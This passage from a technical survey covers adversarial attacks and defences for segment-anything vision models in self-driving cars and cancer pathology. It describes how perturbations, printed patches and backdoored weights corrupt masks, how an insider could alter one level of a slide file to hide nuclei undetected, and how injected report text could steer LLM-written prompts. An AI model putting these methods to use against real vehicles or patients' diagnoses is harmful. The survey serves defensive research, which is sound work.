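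Such a patch could make a car brake or swerve for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Suryanto and colleagues trained it to work between 1.8 and 2.6 metres from the camera, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a fifth of a second. It might therefore be more of a problem for slow vehicles, such as delivery robots or shuttles, unless it also works from much further away. Results at other positions favoured an attacker, but those tests were also run in the simulator. Real cameras, dirt, rain and worn paint could weaken the effect.

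These physical attacks targeted conventional networks with fixed classes. Published tests of a printed patch against a SAM-type model in a vehicle are hard to find, if any exist. The traffic-cone trigger for SAM 2 is related, but it requires a backdoored model and was tested with digital cones.

The results for conventional networks are also hard to apply to a promptable model. SAM has no "road" class, so a patch can't make it mislabel the road as a wall. If a detector supplies SAM's box prompts, the detector might be the easier target. When SAM 3 is prompted with "pedestrian", a patch would have to make it segment a nonexistent pedestrian or miss a real one. Testing whether this is possible would require placing printed patches in front of a real camera, at distances where the car still has time to brake.

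## Tissue slides: how the models are used and what has been measured

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases from thin slices of tissue, which they view under a microscope or, increasingly, on a screen. Researchers use promptable models on scanned slides mainly to outline cell nuclei, either to label training data or to measure the tissue. A scan can stay on a server for years, so an attacker with access to it has far more time than one who targets a moving car.

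### From glass slide to tiles

A laboratory cuts tissue into slices a few micrometres thick, mounts them on glass and stains them. The most common stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns nuclei blue or purple and most other tissue pink. A slide scanner, which *Deep Learning Models for Digital Pathology* (2019) describes as an optical microscope under robotic control, then photographs the slide in squares or strips. Software stitches the images into one whole-slide image.

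*Computational Pathology for Brain Disorders* (2023) gives an example of a slide image of about 15 gigabytes. At three bytes per pixel, that is 5 billion pixels, or roughly 4,800 tiles of 1024×1024. The file stores the image as a pyramid, a set of copies at different magnifications, and cuts each level into tiles so that a viewer loads only what is on the screen. Pathologists pan and zoom through the pyramid (*Scale Stain*, 2016), while segmentation software usually works through one level tile by tile. The software can then use the masks to count nuclei, describe the shape of glands or add up the area of a tumour.

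SAM's results depend on the scale of the tiles. At 0.5 micrometres per pixel, a nucleus 8 micrometres wide is 16 pixels wide, the width of one cell in SAM's feature grid. If the software cuts out a 256×256 tile and enlarges it to 1024×1024, the same nucleus is four grid cells wide. *Supervise Less, See More* (2025) reports that without this enlargement, SAM can respond to whole regions of tissue rather than individual nuclei. SAM may also merge touching nuclei into one mask, which lowers the nucleus count even if the mask covers the right pixels.

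### The original models on tissue

*Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Digital Pathology* (Deng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that SAM did well on large connected objects but was unreliable on dense ones, even with 20 prompts per image. At 20 prompts per tile, a slide with 4,800 tiles would take 96,000 prompts. *On generalisability of segment anything model for nuclear instance segmentation* (Xu, Goetz and Rajpoot, 2024) therefore used a nucleus detector to supply the boxes or points, so the detector's mistakes carry over into SAM's segmentations.

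The newer models still perform poorly on pathology images without adaptation. *SAMPO-Path* (2025) reports a Dice score of 42.3 percent for SAM 2 on CPM17, a set of brain tissue images, compared with 81.1 percent for a model adapted to pathology. On SegPC, which contains images of plasma cells, SAM 3 had an F1 score of 30.4 percent, lower than SAM 2's 43.2 percent. An attack on an unadapted model would have little accuracy to reduce, so the adapted models are the ones worth testing.

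### PathoSAM

In *Segment Anything for Histopathology*, Griebel, Archit and Pape (2025) fine-tuned SAM on six public datasets of H&E images with outlined nuclei. They tested the resulting model, PathoSAM, on separate images from those six datasets and on six other datasets not used in training.

In the interactive test, software derived a click or box from the true outline and then made up to seven rounds of corrections. With only one click or box, PathoSAM outperformed both SAM and µSAM, the general microscopy model from *Segment Anything for Microscopy*. After the corrections, PathoSAM and µSAM were about equal and almost perfect, and SAM was clearly worse. The simulated prompts do not include the variation between boxes drawn by different users.

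The automatic mode needs no prompts. An extra decoder predicts which pixels belong to nuclei and how far each pixel is from the nearest centre and boundary. Software then uses these distances to separate neighbouring nuclei. PathoSAM did better than five other automatic methods on average across the twelve datasets. The automatic mode has no clicks or boxes to tamper with, but both modes depend on the image encoder, so someone who can alter the pixels could attack either one.

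The score in these tests is

TP / (TP + FP + FN)

averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. As before, TP, FP and FN count the correct, false and missed outlines. Suppose an image has 100 nuclei and the model outlines 90, of which 80 match a true nucleus at the lowest threshold. The score at that threshold is 80 / (80 + 10 + 20), or 0.73. If only 50 match at a stricter threshold, it is 50 / (50 + 40 + 50), or 0.36, although the count is still 90. Slightly wrong outlines therefore lower the score much more than they distort a count. Griebel and colleagues show the scores in charts, which make the ranking clearer than the exact gaps.

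PathoSAM outlines nuclei but doesn't classify them by cell type. When the task was to find only lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, the automatic mode outlined all the other nuclei too. A measurement that depends on cell type therefore needs a separate classification step, which an attacker could also target.

### PathSegmentor

A user of PathSegmentor describes the target in words. The prompts follow a fixed pattern that names the structure, the object and the organ, such as "nuclei-level neoplastic in breast pathology". In *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 275,000 combinations of image, mask and label from public datasets, with labels covering 160 categories.

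The table shows overall Dice scores on test images from 16 datasets that also supplied training images for PathSegmentor.

| Model | What it receives | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| PathSegmentor | One phrase | 0.671 |
| MedSAM | One box around all the target objects | 0.526 |
| nnU-Net, trained separately for each dataset | Image only | 0.502 |
| BiomedParse, a general medical model | One phrase | 0.242 |

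The comparison between PathSegmentor and MedSAM is rather one-sided, because a single box around hundreds of scattered nuclei gives MedSAM little information about where they are. MedSAM did better with a box around each object, but this took about 15 times as many prompts. On four datasets that were not used to train PathSegmentor, its Dice scores for nuclei ranged from 0.319 to 0.705.

PathSegmentor returns one mask for everything that matches the phrase. This works for measuring tumour area, but touching nuclei merge into one region, so even an accurate mask may give a wrong count. The attacks on SAM 3's phrases don't carry over directly, because PathSegmentor builds on a different model, SEEM. PathSegmentor selects the candidate mask that best matches the phrase, and Chen and colleagues describe no equivalent of SAM 3's presence score.

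They do suggest letting a language model read clinical reports and write the prompts. As with SAM 3, text planted in a report could then change what the segmentation model outlines.

### Research tools and clinical products

PathoSAM runs in QuPath, a popular slide viewer, through a plugin called SAM-API, and in the image viewer napari through µSAM's own plugin. Griebel and colleagues also provide scripts that process entire slides. Their user study consists of examples from breast tissue, in which PathoSAM captured nuclei better than SAM when each was given a single click or box.

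SAM-API lets users enter the web address of any compatible model file, so they can easily switch from SAM to PathoSAM but can just as easily load a backdoored model. A laboratory could reduce this risk by allowing only files it has approved.

Other tools use parts of SAM without prompts. CellViT uses SAM's pretrained image encoder and was more accurate than PathoSAM at distinguishing types of nuclei. Maqsood, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Free Lightweight SAM Adaptation for Histopathology Nuclei Segmentation with Strong Cross-Dataset Generalization*, also adapted SAM to outline nuclei automatically. Users of these tools may not know that SAM is involved, yet perturbations computed on the public SAM can transfer to fine-tuned models.

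All of these are research or annotation tools, and the papers that introduce them do not describe them as cleared medical devices. You can't tell from research papers whether any cleared or certified pathology product contains a SAM-type model. SAM's licence allows commercial use, and a company could build on the encoder without advertising it, so a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer whether a product uses one.

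### Is there any video memory to attack?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, whose BadVSFM attack plants backdoors in SAM 2, name digital pathology as an application of such video models. They cite *Path-SAM2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for this, but Path-SAM2 segments single still images, and the paper describes no memory bank or frame propagation. The model combines features from SAM 2's encoder with those from UNI, an encoder trained on over 100 million pathology images. It replaces the user's clicks with learned vectors, one for each tissue class.

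A backdoor in SAM 2's image encoder could still affect Path-SAM2, although the features from UNI might limit the damage. An attack that works only through memory would have no effect, because Path-SAM2 does not use memory. The paper reports Dice scores of 85 to 92 percent on three datasets, but the IoU score is higher than the Dice score on each one. This is impossible if both scores describe the same masks, so the accuracy figures warrant some caution.

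Pathology has image sequences that could suit SAM 2, including focus stacks and serial sections. In a focus stack, the scanner photographs the same tissue at several depths, so each nucleus stays in nearly the same place from one image to the next. *Z-Stack Scanning can Improve AI Detection of Mitosis* (2025) used stacks of five depths to look for dividing cells, and *PathoS2VD* (2026) used 80 slides with 19 depths each. Serial sections are consecutive slices of the same tissue block. *Beyond the section plane* (2026) aligned up to 20 of them, each 4 micrometres thick, and linked nuclei from slice to slice.

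None of these studies uses SAM 2's memory. In *Anatomical effects of ablation of the anterior retina in small animal eyes*, researchers used the original SAM on serial sections, but only to remove the background from each one. They placed a click in the centre of the image and background clicks in the corners, and aligned the sections in a separate step.

Radiology is further along than pathology in treating image stacks as video. *SAM & SAM 2 in 3D Slicer* (2024) describes an extension that uses the slices of a CT or MRI scan as frames and carries a mask through them in both directions. A pathology tool that did the same with a focus stack could be open to attacks on the model's memory.

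### A universal perturbation for pathology models

The strongest adversarial evidence on tissue concerns models that turn a tile into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier identifies the type of tissue. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven of these feature extractors on nine classes of colorectal tissue, such as fat, mucus and tumour. They computed a single pattern δ by minimising the average of

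cos(F(x), F(x + δ))

where F(x) stands for the features of tile x. Like the attacks on SAM's image encoder, this targets the features and not the final output. While computing the pattern, they also hid random parts of it and ignored some of the model's attention. This made the attack slightly weaker on the model they used but better at transferring to others.

Computing the pattern required only 900 tiles and about 13 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It was computed on a model called UNI2-h and reduced that model's accuracy to 12.3 percent, about what guessing would give with nine classes. The same pattern also lowered accuracy from 97.2 to 25.5 percent on Virchow2 and from 96.4 to 48.7 percent on Prov-GigaPath, although it was made without access to those models. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

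The next table compares this pattern with two that need more information about the target. Without an attack, accuracy was about 97 percent.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on tiles used to make the pattern (%) | Accuracy on new tiles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact tile | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| The type of tissue | 1.4 | 29.8 |
| Neither | 14.1 | 12.3 |

An attacker with a copy of one patient's slide can therefore cause errors on nearly every tile they choose, but those perturbations don't work on other tiles. The universal pattern works on tiles the attacker hasn't seen, but it doesn't cause them all to be given the same diagnosis. A laboratory would probably notice if its software suddenly misclassified most of its slides.

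The perturbation budget was 20/255, twice what most of the attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3 used. The tiles had already been colour-corrected and cut to 224×224 pixels. On a real slide, the attacker would have to repeat the pattern across thousands of tiles, and it might work less well if the software later cut the tiles in different places, rescaled them or corrected their colours.

None of this shows what would happen to a mask, and Wang, Yang and colleagues leave segmentation and cell counting to future work. Path-SAM2 is the segmentation model most closely connected to these results, because its second encoder, UNI, is an earlier relative of UNI2-h. A pattern that disrupts UNI could corrupt some of the features Path-SAM2 uses, but those from SAM 2 might still be good enough to produce a usable mask.

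### Training against perturbations

In *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025) tried to make a feature extractor harder to attack. Their images came from 303 patients and covered seven brain tissue diagnoses. Their method uses the fact that most pathology datasets contain several tiles from each slide and sometimes several slides from each patient. During training, an attack alters a tile so that its features move away from those of other tiles from the same slide and patient, and the model learns to bring them back together.

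The table shows classification accuracy in percent, with attacks at 8/255. The second method also trains against attacks, but compares only different versions of the same tile.

| Training | Tiles, clean | Tiles, attacked | Patients, clean | Patients, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 83.1 | 5.5 | 90.0 | 3.3 |
| Attacks, single tiles only | 44.8 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Attacks, with slides and patients | 66.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

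The test set had 60 patients. The model trained without attacks classified 54 of them correctly on clean images but only 2 under attack. The best hardened model classified 46 correctly in both cases, eight fewer than the first model on clean images. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

The images also differ from ordinary stained slides because the dataset, OpenSRH, was made with a laser imaging technique that surgeons can use on fresh tissue during an operation. Like the universal perturbation, the defense was tested on feature extractors and classifiers, so it is unclear whether it would protect the fine outlines a segmentation model must produce.

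Published direct attacks on SAM-type models with tissue images seem not to exist, or are at least hard to find. Because attacks work on general photographs, someone with PathoSAM's public weights could probably disrupt its masks, but no one has published a measurement of how large a perturbation this would take.

### Frozen tissue, stains and scanners

Slides vary a great deal even without an attacker, because laboratories use different stains and scanners and sometimes freeze tissue during an operation instead of embedding it in wax. PathoSAM's automatic mode handled one change of stain well but did poorly on CryoNuSeg, which contains frozen tissue from ten organs. Part of the difficulty came from the reference outlines, which sometimes overlapped or didn't fit the nuclei. SAM 2 had a Dice score of only 35.8 percent on the same dataset in the *SAMPO-Path* tests.

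A natural shift can therefore reduce accuracy as much as some attacks, but it is easier to correct. A few corrective clicks greatly improved PathoSAM's results on frozen tissue, whereas extra clicks did not restore SAM's masks on adversarially perturbed photographs. A laboratory can also find out beforehand that its model performs poorly on frozen tissue, but ordinary test slides would not reveal a weakness to adversarial perturbations.

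Shifts can hinder attackers too. When Wang, Yang and colleagues added their colorectal pattern to tiles from six other tumour types, accuracy fell by only about 20 percent. An attacker would probably do better with tiles from the same organ and laboratory as the target.

PathSegmentor's scores drop between datasets that differ in organs, stains and labelling methods as well as scanners, so the drop can't be attributed to the scanner alone. Scanning the same slides on several scanners would better isolate the scanner's effect. The *Z-Stack* study did this with 22 brain tumour slides and three scanners, but it tested the detection of dividing cells and did not include a promptable model. If PathoSAM were tested this way, any difference between its masks for the same slide would have to come from the scanning.

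### Six missing nuclei

The effect of missing masks on a diagnosis depends on which nuclei are missing. Some tests stain a particular protein brown and report the percentage of tumour nuclei that are positive. If 30 of 100 tumour nuclei are positive, the result is 30 percent.

| What the software misses | Positive nuclei counted | All nuclei counted | Index (%) | Score at one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
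| Nothing | 30 | 100 | 30.0 | 1.00 |
| A fifth of the positive nuclei | 24 | 94 | 25.5 | 0.94 |
| A fifth of all nuclei, evenly | 24 | 80 | 30.0 | 0.80 |

The last column uses the formula from the PathoSAM tests and assumes that every remaining outline is correct. The model that misses 20 nuclei evenly still gives the correct index. The model that selectively misses six scores better on a benchmark, but its index could put the patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. It would, however, give a more accurate count of nuclei per square millimetre, because it lowers that count by only 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other model.

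Such a bias can also arise by accident. If 10 of the 30 positive nuclei touch in pairs and the software merges each pair, it counts 25 positive nuclei out of 95, an index of 26.3 percent. An attacker would want to cause a similar bias deliberately. The attack that hides one region of a photograph while leaving the rest intact suggests that selective damage is possible, but hiding positive nuclei scattered among negative ones would be harder.

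### Who could alter a slide, and who would notice

The attacker would most likely be an insider or someone who has broken into the hospital's network. They could alter the slide file on the scanner's computer, in the image archive, or in software that converts files between formats. Tampering with the glass is much less practical because, at half a micrometre per pixel, a physical pattern would need details far smaller than a nucleus and aligned with the scanner's pixels.

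The pyramid could help the attacker hide the change, because each magnification is stored as a separate copy and the attacker could alter only the one that the segmentation software reads. A pathologist looking at the whole slide would then see untouched pixels, and after zooming in might notice faint noise at most. But the change would have to survive compression when the attacker saved the altered level.

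A pathologist would probably notice if a large area had no masks, or if the software labelled an obvious tumour as fat. A drop in the share of brown nuclei from 30 to 25.5 percent is much harder to see. Recounting a random sample of 100 nuclei by hand would not reliably detect it, because the standard error would be about 4.6 percentage points. Overlaying the masks on the image would work better, since six of the 30 brown nuclei would have no outline.

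The pathologist might still take this for the model's usual error rate. Comparing the shares of positive and negative nuclei that the model misses would show whether it misses one kind more often, but not whether someone caused the errors. To check, the laboratory could scan the glass slide again and run the same software on the new file. If the software then detected the missing nuclei, the laboratory would have reason to examine the original file more closely.

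## Defences and what they cost

A defence can look effective just because it was tested against an attack that was not designed for it. A fixed attack is computed without regard to the defence, usually on the undefended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for example by computing gradients on the hardened weights. Attackers will adapt once they know about a defence, so results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of security.

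Even adaptive tests can overestimate robustness. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retested well-known robust segmentation models with stronger and more varied attacks. Most of the models were far more sensitive than earlier reports suggested, and different models were often vulnerable to different attacks.

### Hardening the model

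The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training. Before each update of the weights, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it to produce the correct mask from the altered image. The training minimises the average over many images of

max over |δ| ≤ ε of Loss(f(x + δ, p), y)

where f is the model, p the prompt, y the true mask and ε the perturbation budget. If each attack takes ten steps, training costs about eleven times as much as usual.

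Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this drawback in *Robust SAM* by changing only 512 of SAM's 94 million parameters. They call their model RobustSAM, but it is unrelated to the RobustSAM for degraded images that did poorly with users' boxes.

Long and colleagues generated their training images with a new attack designed to defeat click and box prompts together. SAM's image features consist of many channels, each responding to a different pattern. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the mask changed, once with a click and once with a box. They then listed the five most influential channels for each type of prompt and kept those on both lists. The attack pushes these channels towards the negative of their normal values over 20 steps.

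The new attack succeeds on an image if the IoU with the original mask falls below 0.5 for both the click and the box. At a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 75.6 percent of SA-1B images, compared with 44.5 percent for an attack computed with boxes and 3.3 percent for one computed with clicks. On SAM 2, the new attack succeeded on 36.9 percent.

For the defence, Long and colleagues adapted the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder. They wrote the weights W of each layer as

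W = U · P · Vᵀ

where U and V describe patterns that the layer responds to, and the diagonal matrix P contains one number for the strength of each pattern. They trained only P. If a perturbation mainly excites a pattern with strength 0.5, training can reduce that strength to 0.1, but it can't create a new pattern.

They trained on altered photographs from PASCAL VOC. The table shows mIoU in percent before and after hardening, with attacks at 16/255.

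| Dataset | Click, clean | Box, clean | Click attack | Box attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 29.5 → 50.8 | 16.9 → 39.5 | 6.4 → 35.0 |
| COCO | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 5.9 → 29.6 |
| SA-1B | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 23.7 → 52.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

Hardening raised every score under attack by at least 20 points, but it lowered clean accuracy with boxes by 6 to 20 points. The higher click scores on VOC and COCO probably have little to do with robustness. Training on VOC's masks may have taught SAM to select the whole object when a click is ambiguous. Three other ways of adapting SAM to the same altered images also raised these click scores. Some of the improvement under attack could have the same cause.

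Hardening raises average IoU with boxes only if more than about 18 percent of images are under attack on VOC, or 42 percent on SA-1B. These figures come from comparing clean box scores with scores under the new attack, and they are rough because the scores under attack may not come from boxes alone. Few systems would face attacks that often, so the case for this kind of hardening depends on some failures being much worse than others.

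The tests used fixed attacks, and the paper describes none recomputed against the hardened model. An attacker could easily recompute one, since gradients can still be calculated with the 512 changed numbers. Stronger attacks were also available. At 8/255, the new attack succeeded on only 16 to 36 percent of images, while Croce and Hein had already ruined most masks by attacking all the image features. When Wang and colleagues adapted earlier attacks to SAM 3, a universal version of Long and colleagues' attack left AP at 47.5, while Xia and colleagues' attack left it at 21.8.

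In the earlier *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) used adversarial examples to make SAM more accurate on ordinary images rather than more robust to attack. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn each training photograph into a compact code, shifted the code slightly in a direction that worsened SAM's mask, and generated a new photograph from it. A second network kept the objects' shapes in line with the original masks. Fine-tuning SAM on these images raised its average mIoU over 14 datasets by 1.3 points, but they did not test the model under attack.

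Li and colleagues also fine-tuned SAM on ordinary pixel perturbations for comparison. This lowered mIoU with box prompts from 54.1 to 33.5 percent on Cityscapes street scenes and from 84.8 to 65.8 percent on microscope images of cell nuclei. The fine-tuning method itself, and not only the adversarial training, may have caused some of the drop, because fine-tuning on regenerated photographs without any adversarial shift also lowered the average, from 76 percent for the original SAM to below 70 percent.

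Hardening similarly reduces accuracy on clean images in conventional driving models. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) hardened a road-scene detector with RobustDet, a published method. Average precision on clean BDD100K images fell from 30.2 to 19.8, while precision under attack rose from 0.2 to 6.2. They note that better training settings might improve both figures. The hardened brain-tissue classifier showed the same trade-off.

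In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) trained a new mask decoder for SAM 2 on images with altered colours and warped shapes. The decoder, RUAC, estimates uncertainty for each pixel. They report better masks and more reliable uncertainty on single frames from 23 datasets, but they explicitly aimed for calibration, not worst-case robustness. For SAM 3, the retrained detector in Wang and colleagues' study barely helped against the original attack. No published version of either model seems to have withstood a strong pixel attack recomputed against it.

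### Filtering the image

Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine detail, so a filter that removes fine detail may remove them. For example, a filter might replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the row. This shrinks a perturbation of +8, −8, +8, −8 to about a third of its size, because each average is +2.7 or −2.7, but leaves one of +8, +8, +8, +8 unchanged.

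An attacker who knows the filter can find perturbations that survive it by treating the filter and the model as one function. With g for the filter and L for the attack's objective, the attacker minimises

L(p, g(x + δ))

and the chain rule carries the gradient from the mask back through the filter to the original pixels.

JPEG compression seems to block gradient-based attacks because it rounds numbers. If it rounds to multiples of 10, both 23 and 24 become 20, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker can avoid this by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation, since changing 23 to 26 changes the stored value from 20 to 30. If the defence uses a random filter, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws of the filter.

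Purification tries to restore the original image. DiffPure, a method from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. According to *Divide and Conquer* (2025), strong noise also destroys content the model needs, while weak noise may leave the attack intact. The paper's method applies the strongest noise only to the regions that matter most to the model's prediction.

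The DiffPure paper tested adaptive attacks and reported the best robustness at the time. Such attacks are difficult because computing gradients through a diffusion model takes a lot of memory, and the gradients can vanish or explode over its many steps. A year later, *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed to overcome these problems and reported success against diffusion-based purification.

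These purification methods were developed for image classifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a more recent example, reports results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, whose images are only 32×32 pixels. Segmentation is more sensitive to small changes, because a purifier that slightly redraws an object can preserve its class but spoil its outline. If the edge of a nucleus 16 pixels wide moves inwards by 2 pixels on every side, the nucleus loses 44 percent of its area. Purification would also add a delay, which matters more in a car than for stored slides.

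Researchers who study attacks tried simple filters on SAM 3, but the filters failed even against fixed attacks, including those in the study by Zhou, Hu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues left such filters out of their tests because it is hard to tell whether a filter defends anything when it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's output, whatever the attacker knows. The main method for segmentation is randomized smoothing, in which the software adds random noise to many copies of the image, segments each copy and takes a vote for every pixel. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) gives the guaranteed radius as

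R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q is the probability of the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds for any perturbation whose squared changes, added over all pixel values, come to at most R².

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) certifies only some pixels, because checking every pixel separately would take too many noisy copies of the image. The software gives no answer for a pixel if the vote among the copies is too close, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains. These pixels are likely to be near object edges, where noise most easily changes the result, so the certificate may omit much of the outline.

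The guaranteed radius is tiny compared with the attacks on SAM. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the same answer wins 99 percent of the time. R is then 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. An attack at 8/255 on a 1008×1008 colour image can reach a size of

(8/255) · √(3 × 1008²) = 55

which is nearly 100 times as large. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.58 evenly over the image, each value changes by less than a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Increasing σ to 1, which would bury the picture in noise, would still give a radius of only 2.33. A 256×256 pathology tile has fewer pixels, but an 8/255 attack on it can still reach a size of 14.

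The same certificate covers a large change to a single pixel but not a printed patch, since even turning a 10×10 square from black to white is a change of size 17.

Newer work tries to improve these guarantees. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with diffusion models, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) aims to reduce the computation certificates need. None of these papers appears to certify a promptable model. A SAM certificate would presumably hold only for the prompt used to compute it. Running the driving version of SAM on 100 noisy copies, at 172 milliseconds each, would take about 17 seconds per image. A certificate guarantees only that the mask is stable, so a wrong mask can also be certified.

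### Checking the output

If an attack on the model succeeds, other software may still detect the failure. The kinds of failure it can detect depend on what it compares.

| Check | Could reveal | Would probably miss | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several prompts for one object | A bad click or box | Damage to the shared image features | Reworded phrases on SAM 3, fixed attack |
| Mask size and continuity | A mask that suddenly jumps or grows | An object that never had a mask | Video filter on SAM 3, fixed attack |
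| A second camera model | Objects that only one model finds | An attack that fools both in the same way | Conventional models on road scenes, fixed and adaptive attacks |
| A second sensor | An object missing from the camera's masks | Objects that the sensor can't pick up | None known with a promptable model |

Comparing the masks from different prompts takes little extra compute because SAM can reuse the image features. Software could shift a box by a few pixels in several directions and reject the result if the masks differ widely. This might catch some of the boxes in the BREPS tests for which a one-pixel change could spoil the mask, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Comparing a click's mask with a box's mask might also catch attacks computed only for clicks, which often leave the box mask intact. Neither comparing prompts nor cleaning up a set of clicks helps against damage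 to the image features.

Size and continuity checks work best when a wrong mask has an unusual size or changes suddenly. If a cyclist's mask grows from 2,000 to 9,000 pixels between two frames, it has probably spread to cover something else. But an attack that shrinks a mask by 2 percent per frame removes almost half of it in a second without any sudden change.

A missing object is harder to detect because it leaves no odd mask to inspect. A tracker could raise an alarm when an established mask disappears, but it would also raise one when a pedestrian steps behind a parked car. If the attack begins before the pedestrian appears, the tracker has no earlier mask to lose, and only an independent source can reliably reveal that someone is there.

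Uncertainty maps also cover the background, so RUAC could in principle mark the place where an erased pedestrian stands. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses uncertainty to detect attacks on conventional segmentation models. However, an attacker can aim for confident errors, as Attack-SAM does by giving an object's pixels typical background scores. RUAC would therefore also need tests against attacks that lower its uncertainty.

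Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of agreement between models, comparing an object detector with a conventional segmentation model on 1,000 BDD100K images. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the fraction of each model's detections that match the other's. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score raises an alarm.

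Chen and colleagues attacked one model at a time at 16/255 and tested 30 pairs. The best pairs had an AUC of 99.9 percent, meaning that an attacked image almost always had a lower consistency score than a clean one. They also tried an adaptive attack that fooled both models while making their outputs agree. For the pair they examined, this raised the average score to 0.52, compared with 0.10 or less for attacks on one model and 0.91 for clean images. The AUC was still 95 percent at the strongest setting reported. This is better evidence than most defences have, although they acknowledge that the adaptive attack could be better designed.

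False alarms could still be a problem. If a threshold wrongly flags 1 percent of clean frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second will trigger 18 false alarms a minute. An alarm also doesn't restore the missing masks, so the vehicle needs another way to drive safely or stop.

The best pairs consisted of models with similar encoders. Attacks transferred easily between them but caused different errors in each, often by adding false objects, so the outputs disagreed. Such pairs may be the wrong choice against an attack that makes objects vanish, because the outputs would agree if both showed an empty road.

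A model with a different encoder is a more independent check. An attack on a detector lowered the precision of a segmentation model with the same type of encoder from 19.8 to 1.5, but it lowered the precision of a model with a different type of encoder only from 21.0 to 9.4. A second product built on SAM is therefore a poor check on the first. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) describes SAM as a single point of risk for the models built on it and presents an attack that disrupts them using only SAM's encoder.

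Lidar or radar is even more independent, because changing the camera's pixels doesn't change the sensor's measurements. The protection is weaker if the network that interprets the lidar data was trained on SAM's labels. In pathology, the closest equivalent is rescanning the glass slide. This would expose a change to the first file but not a backdoor in the model, because the same model would process both scans.

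### Signed weights, records and retraining

None of the earlier defences shows where a model came from. Signatures, provenance records and retraining address this, but for promptable models they are engineering proposals, and no published measurements show how many backdoors they would stop.

To sign a model, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weight file and encrypts it with a private key. Users can check the signature with the matching public key. This is stronger than a checksum on a download page, because someone who breaks into the page can replace both the file and the checksum but can't forge the signature without the key. But neither shows that the publisher trained the model honestly. The creator of a backdoored SAM like the one Guan and colleagues demonstrated could also give it a valid signature.

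A provenance record lists the base checkpoint, the training data, the code and the people responsible for each step. It should cover learned prompts as well as weights. If a dataset later turns out to contain doctored images, the record shows which models used it. But the record depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and an accurate entry for a dataset doesn't reveal a trigger hidden in ten of its images. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the results, but this is expensive, and small numerical differences between runs can lead to different weights.

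A team can remove a backdoor in third-party weights by retraining from a trusted base, such as Meta's original checkpoint. Further training of the suspect model failed to remove the BadVSFM backdoor. But if the team reuses the third party's data and some of the images are doctored, retraining from the trusted base could plant the backdoor again.

These measures protect the weights but not the images, so a perturbation works just as well on a correctly signed model. A camera or slide scanner could sign its images too. That would reveal changes made after capture, but not a printed adversarial patch that was already in view.

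## Automotive assurance rules and promptable segmentation

No published defence reliably protects a SAM-type model from strong attacks, so a carmaker that uses such a model has to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe despite this weakness. Several automotive rules cover adversarial inputs, either by name or in general terms, but they give little guidance on the features that make a promptable model unusual.

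The table shows what each rule would cover in a driverless car where a detector draws boxes around pedestrians and a fine-tuned SAM 2 outlines and follows them.

| Rule | Current edition | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Harm from faults in electronics and software | A hardware error corrupts the stored first frame |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm without any fault | Drops on the windscreen hide a pedestrian |
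| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity engineering | Someone alters the camera feed |
| UN Regulation 155 | 2021, amended 2025 | Approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity | An authority checks the protection of the camera feed |
| UN Regulation 156 | 2021 | Approval of software updates | The carmaker sends new weights to its cars |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The carmaker sets requirements for the masks |
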